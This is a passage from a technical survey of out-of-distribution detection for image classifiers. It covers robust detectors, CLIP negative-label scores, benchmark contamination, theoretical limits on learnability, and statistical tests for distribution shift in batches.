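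Several other recent detectors aim to withstand attacks in practice. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) generates fake outliers in feature space and trains the network to move ID and OOD features towards separate stable points. *HALO* (2025) adapts an existing method of training classifiers on attacked images and adds a loss term to preserve performance on unaltered ones. PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), needs no retraining. It alters each input to lower the network's confidence, because that confidence usually falls further for OOD inputs.

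Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, point out that PRO helps against attacks in one direction but can fail in the other. Their detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of the input and computes the median score m and the typical deviation d from it. With high scores meaning normal inputs, the final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d),

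where t is the value that 95% of ID inputs exceed. An input thus gets a bonus for stability only if its median score is already high enough to look normal. Without this condition, some plainly unfamiliar images would benefit because their scores are low but very stable.

On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03) reduced the softmax baseline's average AUROC to 0.038. The best version of PRO reached 0.196 and the best version of ROSS reached 0.588, but ROSS still accepted 82% of the attacked OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. The attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS, so an attack designed for ROSS could lower its AUROC further. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS's resistance as empirical, and the method gives no certified guarantee.

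### Comparing an image with class names

CLIP contains an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. All the vectors have length one, and the dot product z · r measures the similarity between an image vector z and a text vector r. To build a classifier, a user only needs to write a short phrase for each class. MCM, short for maximum concept matching, applies the softmax baseline to these similarities:

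MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(z · rₖ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z · rₖ/τ).

The sum covers the known classes, and the temperature τ is often 0.01. As with ordinary softmax, an image that matches every class poorly can still get a high score if it matches one slightly better than the rest.

NegLabel adds negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Its score is the known classes' share of the total similarity:

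NegLabel(x) = Σ_known exp(z · r/τ) / (Σ_known exp(z · r/τ) + Σ_negative exp(z · r/τ)).

For both scores, a high value indicates a normal image. The following example uses three known signs and one negative label, with τ = 0.01:

| Label or score | Photograph of a stop sign | Photograph of a billboard |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "Give-way sign" | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| "Speed-limit sign" | 0.22 | 0.21 |
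| "Billboard" (negative) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| MCM | 0.997 | 0.936 |
| NegLabel | 0.993 | 0.126 |

For the billboard, dividing every term by the one for "stop sign" gives 1, 0.05 and 0.02 for the known classes and e² = 7.39 for the negative label. The score is therefore 1.07/(1.07 + 7.39) = 0.126.

Negative labels can help even if none of them describes the image. If 10,000 unrelated labels replace "billboard", each with a similarity of 0.15 to both photographs, the stop sign still scores 0.997 but the billboard scores 0.70. The billboard matches the known classes less strongly, so the many small terms from the negative labels make up a larger share of its total. The negative labels thus provide a fixed level against which to judge the known ones.

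### Choosing the negative labels

The original version of NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. It uses the text network to compare each noun and adjective with the known class names and keeps the least similar, typically 10,000. This reduces the chance that a negative label also describes a normal image.

In the ImageNet comparison by Hu and colleagues, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4% across four OOD collections, compared with 43.9% for MCM. On iNaturalist plant photographs, NegLabel reduced FPR95 from MCM's 32.2% to 1.9%, but on textures only from 58.5% to 43.6%. On a separate near-OOD test, NegLabel accepted 69.5% of OOD images. This is expected because NegLabel chooses labels that are unlike the known classes, while the label that best describes a near-OOD image is very similar to one of those classes.

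A language model can supply those closer labels. The EOE method uses one to generate plausible outlier categories for the given set of classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead used a language model to generate 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and these worked better than WordNet labels for all eight image-text models they tested. Closer labels are more likely to cause false alarms. The team discarded any suggestion that matched a known class name, but such a filter could still leave a synonym, which would make normal images of that class look abnormal.

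Hu and colleagues argue that text vectors are poor substitutes for images. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, a mismatch known as the modality gap. They proved that the best vector for each class is a combination of image vectors, so a text vector must differ from it if part of the text vector lies outside the space that the images span. The proof supports their argument less than it may seem to, because that outside part doesn't affect the dot product with any image, except by leaving less length for the rest of the vector. If the image vectors vary even slightly in every direction, nothing lies outside their span, and the minimum difference guaranteed by the proof is zero.

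Their practical remedy starts from the text vectors and adjusts them using the unlabelled images that arrive in operation. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the vectors for the known classes, and one with a score of 0.05 or less updates those for the negative classes. This reduced the average FPR95 from 25.4% to 12.8%, and the near-OOD figure from 69.5% to 52.9%. However, a run of OOD images that confidently match a known class would change that class's vector and could make later OOD images harder to detect.

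CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned images, which probably included many of the plants, textures and scenes that the benchmarks treat as unknown. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the models the correct names of the unknown classes, the average FPR95 fell to 13.8%, so the models could already recognise most of those images. This is only indirect evidence of what was in the pretraining data, because a model may also recognise an unseen class from a name that combines familiar words. Success on classes that CLIP has probably seen is weak evidence that it would detect a road sign introduced after pretraining, which may look unfamiliar and have no established name.

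## How well single-input detectors work and what limits them

A test of a single-input detector pairs a dataset of known classes with a second dataset that represents all other inputs, though it can cover only a tiny part of what a system might meet. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues call the usual pairs relatively arbitrary and note that some have become too easy. For example, a vision transformer had already reached an AUROC above 0.995 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. Leading detectors did consistently worse when the researchers generated images that looked like the training photographs but belonged to none of the known classes.

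### What OpenOOD standardised

Papers on OOD detection long used different test sets, and some tuned their detectors on the same OOD images that they reported results for. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set common rules and applied them to about 40 methods. The benchmark uses four sets of known classes, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, each with fixed near-OOD and far-OOD collections. Any OOD images used to tune or train a detector must come from classes that do not appear in the test. The first version of OpenOOD did not enforce this, so a method could be tested on the same outlier classes it had trained on.

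For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images show specific objects, like the training images, while the far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide OOD images by meaning in this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD collections by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the collections that detectors handled worse were labeled near-OOD.

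The table gives AUROCs for five detectors, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
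| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Of the five detectors, ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD ImageNet images, its AUROC is only 0.022 higher than the 2016 baseline's. Training the classifier with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each photograph, helped more, raising ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822.

OpenOOD also includes a "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the ID inputs. If dogs are a known class, a detector that flags a blurry photograph of a dog as OOD makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found this test a significant challenge for every current approach.

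### Known objects in the test images

An image is OOD for an ImageNet classifier only if it shows nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD collections and found that many did not meet this condition. Sometimes the class definitions overlap, as with the Places category "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class happens to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife.

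These images lower the scores of good classifiers. In a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a missed OOD input. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection.

The table combines these counts with results from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier, and took the lowest FPR95 for each collection. The last column uses only the images that remained after the inspection.

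| OOD collection | Share showing ImageNet objects | Lowest FPR95, all images | Lowest FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

The Places row shows how badly contamination can distort a ranking. A perfect detector would accept at least 95% of the images that show known objects, so its measured FPR95 would be about 57%. The detector that scored 25.3% got a lower FPR95 only because it rejected many images it should have accepted. OpenOOD still uses SSB-hard as half of its near-OOD test for ImageNet.

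Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this problem. They researched each class and looked at every image themselves, using a classifier's top five guesses as reminders of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They discarded anything ambiguous, which left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

Results on NINCO vary greatly between classes. The best combination tested, a Mahalanobis score on a pretrained vision transformer, wrongly accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a similar network trained on a longer list of classes that included "fur seal" classified 92% of them correctly.

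They also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and both Mahalanobis scores each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. On one ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, so a detector that performs well on average on photographs may still be unsafe to install. Müller and Hein later fixed many of these failures by normalising the features.

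### Fi-ImageNet-1k

NINCO's images come from other sources than ImageNet, so a detector may partly be recognising a difference in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed much of that difference in September 2026 by finding OOD images within ImageNet. They started with 2,597 images that had been left without a class when another project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Two annotators independently judged each image, using evidence that included a description by a language model, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed, and an image received a verdict only if everyone agreed.

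The process produced 655 OOD images covering 522 concepts. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly declared outside ImageNet, 197 contained a valid ImageNet object, so even careful people evidently disagree about which objects belong to a class.

A little over half of the 655 images show close relatives of their original class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others are more loosely related to their class, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

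With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The much larger DINOv3-7B, with the normalised relative Mahalanobis score, had the best result of the eight supervised networks, at 64.4%. The best result for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. None of a further 22 classifiers did better than 64.4%, and pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 by an average of only 4.7 percentage points across seven matched pairs of networks.

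With 655 images, sampling error is at most about four points either way, far too little to explain the gap from NINCO. But the two best detectors differed by less than three points on every network, so the order of the top detectors is uncertain. Each figure is also slightly optimistic because it is the best of 21, chosen using the test images.

Every image in this collection had once passed a human check as an example of a known class, so the selection heavily favours images that closely resemble known classes. The error on such images can be 50 times as high as on plant photographs, so these results do not mean that a deployed classifier would accept 65% of the OOD inputs it meets.

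### What the right names reveal

Eight image-text models did worse than the supervised networks when they used only the names of the known classes, with a best FPR95 of 71.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then kept the models and the NegLabel formula fixed and changed only the list of negative labels. The table shows FPR95 for the oldest model, the best one and the average of all eight:

| Negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Average |
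|---|---|---|---|
| None (best other score) | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Distant words from WordNet | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Generated relatives of each known class | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| True names of the OOD images | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Nobody could use the last row in practice, because it requires knowing in advance what the unknown objects will be. The image vectors are the same in every row, however, so SigLIP2-g represents a tayra and a weasel differently enough to separate them, and most of the error at 51.3% comes from not having the right word to compare the image with. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of missing words, because the list of true names is also much shorter, with 522 labels and no extra names, while the generated list has about 19,600.

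Generating more names did not close the gap. With 20 to 40 relatives per known class, the average FPR95 stayed near 59%, and with every name from ten runs of the language model it rose to 60.9%. The extra relatives probably start to match normal images too. The list also determines which OOD images the detector can find. On iNaturalist plants, the distant WordNet words gave an average FPR95 of 1.2%, while the generated relatives gave 40.4%. Combining the lists kept most of the benefit of each, with 5.2% on the plants and 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

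### A class that was not unseen

Mistakes on the ID side of a benchmark can distort results even more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tests a detector for scanned documents that switches off random parts of a transformer and measures how the document's representation changes. With memos as the OOD class, the AUROC was 0.326, so the detector usually scored memos as more normal than the ID documents.

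The detector correctly treated memos as normal, because the network had trained on memos and they were among the data that defined "normal". After Balachandran removed memos from the training set and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The AUROC of two standard detectors also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest neighbours.

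The episode suggests a check for leaks that takes little computation. A network trained on a class usually gives it a distinct cluster of features, so a simple classifier with access to the labels can separate it almost perfectly from the other classes. A detector fitted to the contaminated ID data accepts that cluster as normal. The check therefore flags a leak when the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best detector AUROC is below 0.65. In 52 controlled settings, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

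Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of image datasets and got one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. That pair is very hard but has no leak. It is hard because the network's features for CIFAR-10 images lie among its features for CIFAR-100 images. The audit is reassuring about the usual small-image benchmarks, but it covered only four networks and no benchmark on the scale of ImageNet.

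The same gap remained in clean data, though it was smaller. Across 19 clean settings, the supervised classifier had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors fitted only to ID data nearly always did worse. The difference was usually below 0.1, but for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware the AUROCs were 0.882 and 0.595, respectively.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues attribute this gap to how detectors work. A distance score measures whether an input has unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. The scores often agree with that probability, but Li and colleagues argue that a better formula cannot help where they differ.

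Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. To recognise cats, the network had only needed to tell them from vehicles, and fur or four legs would be enough for that.

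To measure how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each OOD collection, a linear classifier fitted to labelled ID and OOD features and then tested on separating new ones. Real detectors don't have those labels, so if the oracle also fails, Li and colleagues attribute the error to indistinguishable features.

Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features, directions that add noise to a distance without separating the two groups. Li and colleagues estimated it by using the OOD images to choose the 32 to 256 directions that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. Writing A for AUROC, the total error of the ordinary score splits into

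1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_chosen − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_chosen).

The terms on the right are the errors from indistinguishable features, irrelevant features and everything else. For example, if the AUROC is 0.75 with the ordinary score, 0.87 with the chosen directions and 0.90 with the oracle, these errors are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.03, which add up to the total error of 0.25.

On four ImageNet classifiers, choosing the directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best on one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what OOD data to expect cannot choose them in advance. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are attempts to choose the directions from ID data alone, but they improved detection little or not at all on vision transformers.

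Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. The oracle is linear, and a nonlinear boundary might separate features that a linear one can't, so the oracle's error is better understood as an upper limit on the error that the features make unavoidable.

Softmax and logit scores are also limited because normal images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is reasonably unsure about them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection screened to exclude ImageNet objects, the AUROC was only around 0.6. They also found the opposite failure, in which the scores detected images from the "striped" category of Textures no better than chance. That example is less convincing because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues noted, images in this category often show zebras,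 which are an ImageNet class.

### The remedies they tested

Adding a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. When ID and OOD images have the same features, they also have the same logits, because the logits are computed from the features.

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a wide range of images, improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most unknown classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on altered photographs of the known classes by more than 10%, so this training can evidently make a network unsure about known classes when their images are altered, for example by blurring.

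An explicit "unknown" class had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

Methods that measure disagreement between plausible models can become less effective with more ID data. The extra data makes the plausible models more alike, so their disagreement shrinks on all inputs, including OOD ones. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection became worse as the training set grew.

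Increasing network size and pretraining helped, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features was still above 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, and the best of six detectors still performed well below the oracle.

### How far the criticism reaches

The best reply is that the dog example depends on a network that has learned only what separates three classes, and few engineers now start from such a network. A model pretrained on varied images has already learned many distinctions that its final task doesn't require. Barkley and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.970 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with features learned without class labels. Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that pretraining on diverse data that includes examples similar to the OOD inputs "softens the misspecification".

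The oracle is also a demanding standard. It is trained on the same distribution it is tested on, so a method without that information will usually do worse, whatever question it is designed to answer. Li and colleagues would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but that probability depends on what the OOD inputs look like. For unforeseen inputs, a detector that guesses well from ID data may be the best anyone can build.

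Recent benchmarks support the reply for inputs some distance from the known classes. Cleaning 11 test sets roughly halved EVA02-L's average error, from 22.6% to 12.2%, so faulty test data caused part of the apparent failure. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L also made a large difference on NINCO. EVA02-L may have benefited from seeing NINCO's classes during pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but the evidence for such an effect is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested another network and found that this pretraining did not particularly favour the overlapping classes. Li and colleagues, however, found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, for networks pretrained on that collection.

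Close to the known classes, the evidence supports the critics. Even with a network of 6.7 billion parameters and a choice of 21 detectors, the FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was still 64.4%. The negative-label experiment reproduces the oracle's advantage in another form, since the error fell from 51.3% to 6.0% once the model was given labels for what to look for. It also suggests that indistinguishable features are no longer the main obstacle for the best image-text models. The remaining problem is irrelevant features, where the model's features contain the necessary information but the detector can't identify which part of it matters.

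### When detection is learnable

Learning theory asks whether any algorithm could overcome this with enough ID data. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a necessary condition and use it to prove several impossibility theorems. For a decision rule h, let R_in(h) be its average error on ID inputs, R_out(h) its average error on OOD inputs, and α the unknown share of OOD inputs in operation. The overall error is

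R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID examples, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest R_α available within its set of rules H, for every α and every pair of distributions under consideration. The necessary condition is that, for every α below 1,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over the rules in H (strictly, an infimum, since no rule may attain it).

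This is because the algorithm is never given OOD data or the value of α, so it must return the same rule whatever α is. That rule must be nearly optimal both when almost all inputs are ID and when almost all are OOD. The condition holds only if a single rule can achieve this without trading one kind of error for the other.

The condition fails when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. In the earlier example with two Gaussians of variance 1 and means of 0 (ID) and 2 (OOD), a detector that accepts every input makes no ID errors, and one that rejects every input makes no OOD errors, so both minima on the right are zero. But with α = 0.5, even the best rule, which puts the threshold at 1, is wrong 16% of the time.

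Detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Suppose that each rule accepts one interval of the number line, that ID inputs are always 1 or 3, and that OOD inputs are always 2. Any interval containing 1 and 3 also contains 2, so no rule gets all three right, although one rule can avoid all ID errors and another can avoid all OOD errors. In the general theorem, H has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its rules can divide in every possible way. If H also includes a rule that rejects everything and rules that accept arbitrarily many inputs, some non-overlapping pair of distributions violates the condition.

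These are worst-case results over all the distribution pairs the problem allows, so they do not predict how well a detector will do on any particular pair. Detection can become learnable when there are fewer pairs to cover, and Fang and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition instead. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the distribution. They provide algorithms for all the learnable cases, but a user who doesn't know the distribution cannot tell from a non-uniform guarantee how many examples to collect.

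## Statistical tests that compare a batch with the training data

A batch test can reveal changes that no single input shows. It compares the batch with a reference set, a sample from the same source as the training data. A network first reduces each image in both sets to a short list of numbers. The test then computes a statistic that measures the difference between the two sets of numbers, and calculates a p-value from that statistic. The typicality test for density models works this way, with each image reduced to its log-likelihood.

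The reference set shouldn't contain the network's training images. Networks are usually more confident on those, so even a normal batch could look different from them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare each batch with separate validation images.

If two sets of images come from the same distribution, so do the outputs of any fixed network, and a test on those outputs keeps its intended false-alarm rate. But reducing the images to those outputs can remove a real difference between the sets.

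### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as the softmax probability of "stop sign". Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference images whose value is at most z, and F_batch(z) the same share for the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between these cumulative distributions:

D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_batch(z)|.

If 20% of the reference images have a probability of at most 0.5 and 50% of the batch does, D is at least 0.30.

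A classifier with ten classes requires ten such tests. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate and they were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten uses a level of 0.005. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, no matter how the ten numbers depend on one another.

With a very large reference set and a batch of n inputs, the chance of a gap larger than D under the null hypothesis is about 2 exp(−2nD²). Setting this equal to 0.005 gives the smallest gap that triggers an alarm:

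D = √(ln 400 / 2n) ≈ 1.73/√n.

The threshold is about 0.245 for a batch of 50 inputs and 0.055 for 1,000. If the reference set is only as large as the batch, both thresholds rise by a factor of √2.

With the correction, the threshold rises slowly as the number of tests grows. For 50 inputs, it rises from 0.245 when testing ten probabilities to 0.342 when testing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

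A shift is harder to detect when only a small share of the inputs is unusual. If 10% of the inputs come from a new source, the underlying cumulative distributions can move by at most 0.10, however strange those inputs are. The test's threshold stays above 0.10 until the batch has about 300 inputs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Separate tests of each dimension can miss a change in how the dimensions vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares them jointly. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, often the Gaussian kernel

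k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²).

This equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity fades. If X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and Y and Y′ from the distribution behind the batch, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

When the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case.

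Suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, the batch is {2, 3} and γ = 1. The similarity within each set is 0.37, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.10, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.37 + 0.37 − 0.20, or about 0.53.

A permutation test determines whether this is unusually large. It pools the inputs, divides them at random into sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. If b of R random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is

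p = (1 + b)/(1 + R).

There are only three ways to divide the four numbers above into two pairs. The other two give −0.52 and −0.02, so the original division has the largest value. But with only three divisions, an exact p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. Twenty inputs can be divided into two sets of ten in 92,378 ways, so the p-value can be much lower.

MMD compares inputs in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 test images. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version of MMD that does not need to be recomputed on random divisions of the data. It runs hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

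### Training a classifier to separate the samples

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) uses a binary classifier as the test. An engineer divides the reference set and the batch in half, trains a domain classifier on one half of each to predict which set an image came from, and measures its accuracy on the other halves. If the distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%. To conclude that they differ, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires at least 9 correct predictions out of 10, 61 out of 100 or 532 out of 1,000.

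According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), a test that counts a classifier's correct answers is unsuitable for small datasets, because it cannot use the whole sample to compute its statistic, and has low power, because the count is a coarse statistic.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiment

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They altered the test images in ten ways, including random noise, rotation and zoom, attacks on the classifier, and the removal of images from one class. For each change, they varied the share of affected images and recorded how often each method rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

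Black-box shift detection, which comes from earlier work on label shift, uses the existing classifier for the reduction step. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of stop signs and mistakes 10% of other signs for stop signs. If the true share of stop signs rises from 10% to 30%, the predicted share rises from 18% to 34%. Under label shift, the only case the theory covers, a change in class proportions changes the proportions of the predictions unless the classifier's errors make different mixtures of classes produce the same proportions of predictions.

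The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts detected at four batch sizes. The untrained autoencoder is an encoder with random weights that reduces each image to 32 numbers.

| Reduction and test | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
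| Predicted classes, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Softmax probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | Not run |

KS tests on the softmax probabilities gave the best overall results, even though most of the simulated shifts were not pure label shifts. The chi-squared test, which compares how often the classifier predicts each class, did much worse, probably because a change such as blur can lower the classifier's confidence without changing its predictions. The domain classifier was weak with small batches but improved with more images.

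With ten inputs, even the best methods missed about four shifts in five. How quickly detection improved depended on the size of the shift and the share of images affected, as these results for softmax probabilities with KS tests show:

| Simulated shift | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
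| 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of images affected | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% of images affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The small shifts were weak noise, slight rotations and similar transformations, and the removal of images from one class. The test detected the removals 7% of the time with 100 inputs and 70% with 10,000. The results in the row for 10% of images are better than the limit on cumulative distributions would suggest, partly because some of the settings also changed the makeup of the rest of the batch. In one setting, every image belonged to the same class. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better for batches with few affected images.

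The most surprising result was that the tests detected a difference between MNIST's unaltered official training and test images, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same source. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS comparison of just the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference didn't appear to harm the digit classifier. It also didn't affect the experiments with simulated shifts, because those re-split the data at random.

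### A reproduction and a much larger dataset

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the experiment. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points for KS tests on pixels, KS tests on random projections of the pixels, and MMD. The largest difference was 14 points, for random projections with ten inputs. They did not repeat the softmax test, so they did not check the original experiment's main recommendation.

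In the reproduction, all three methods detected every combined change in appearance and class proportions on MNIST with 1,000 images, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. For attacked CIFAR-10 images, both KS methods detected nothing and MMD detected 7%. The attacks barely change the distribution of each pixel, so a test on pixels has little to detect.

Pullu and colleagues then tried artificial data streams in which the relationship between the features and a label changed, while the distribution of the features did not. They tested the features and label together. MMD and the tests based on projections detected the change in all five families of streams, but separate KS tests detected nothing in two of them.

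On a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, the KS tests rejected every block of rows, including those the team had left unchanged. Some columns contained identifiers, and the team had taken rows from fixed positions rather than at random. If identifiers increase down a table, two distant blocks may have none in common, which makes the KS gap 1 even when nothing important has changed. A camera monitor could fail similarly if all its reference images came from one morning.

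A faster approximation of MMD worked better after the team set its threshold using 29 unchanged blocks. For the stronger simulated changes, it detected 80.4% of affected blocks and flagged 3.2% of unaffected ones. The false-alarm rate is somewhat optimistic because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. When the changes altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the method couldn't reliably tell affected blocks from unaffected ones.

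### Why power falls in high dimensions

In *Failing Loudly*, MMD given 100 images detected 28% of shifts when it used raw pixels and 43% when it used 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains why extra dimensions can reduce a test's power.

If two Gaussians have d independent dimensions of variance 1 and their means differ by 1 in a single dimension, the average squared distance is 2d between two points from the same Gaussian and 2d + 1 between two points from different Gaussians. With ten dimensions the averages are 20 and 21, but with 1,000 they are 2,000 and 2,001, so the difference that distinguishes the Gaussians becomes a tiny part of the total.

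For this example, Reddi and colleagues derive

MMD² ≈ 1/(e(d + 2))

when γ is about √d. The value falls from about 0.03 with ten dimensions to 0.0004 with 1,000. The random variation in the estimate also shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√d. The test therefore needs roughly ten times as many inputs to keep the same power when the number of dimensions rises from 10 to 1,000.

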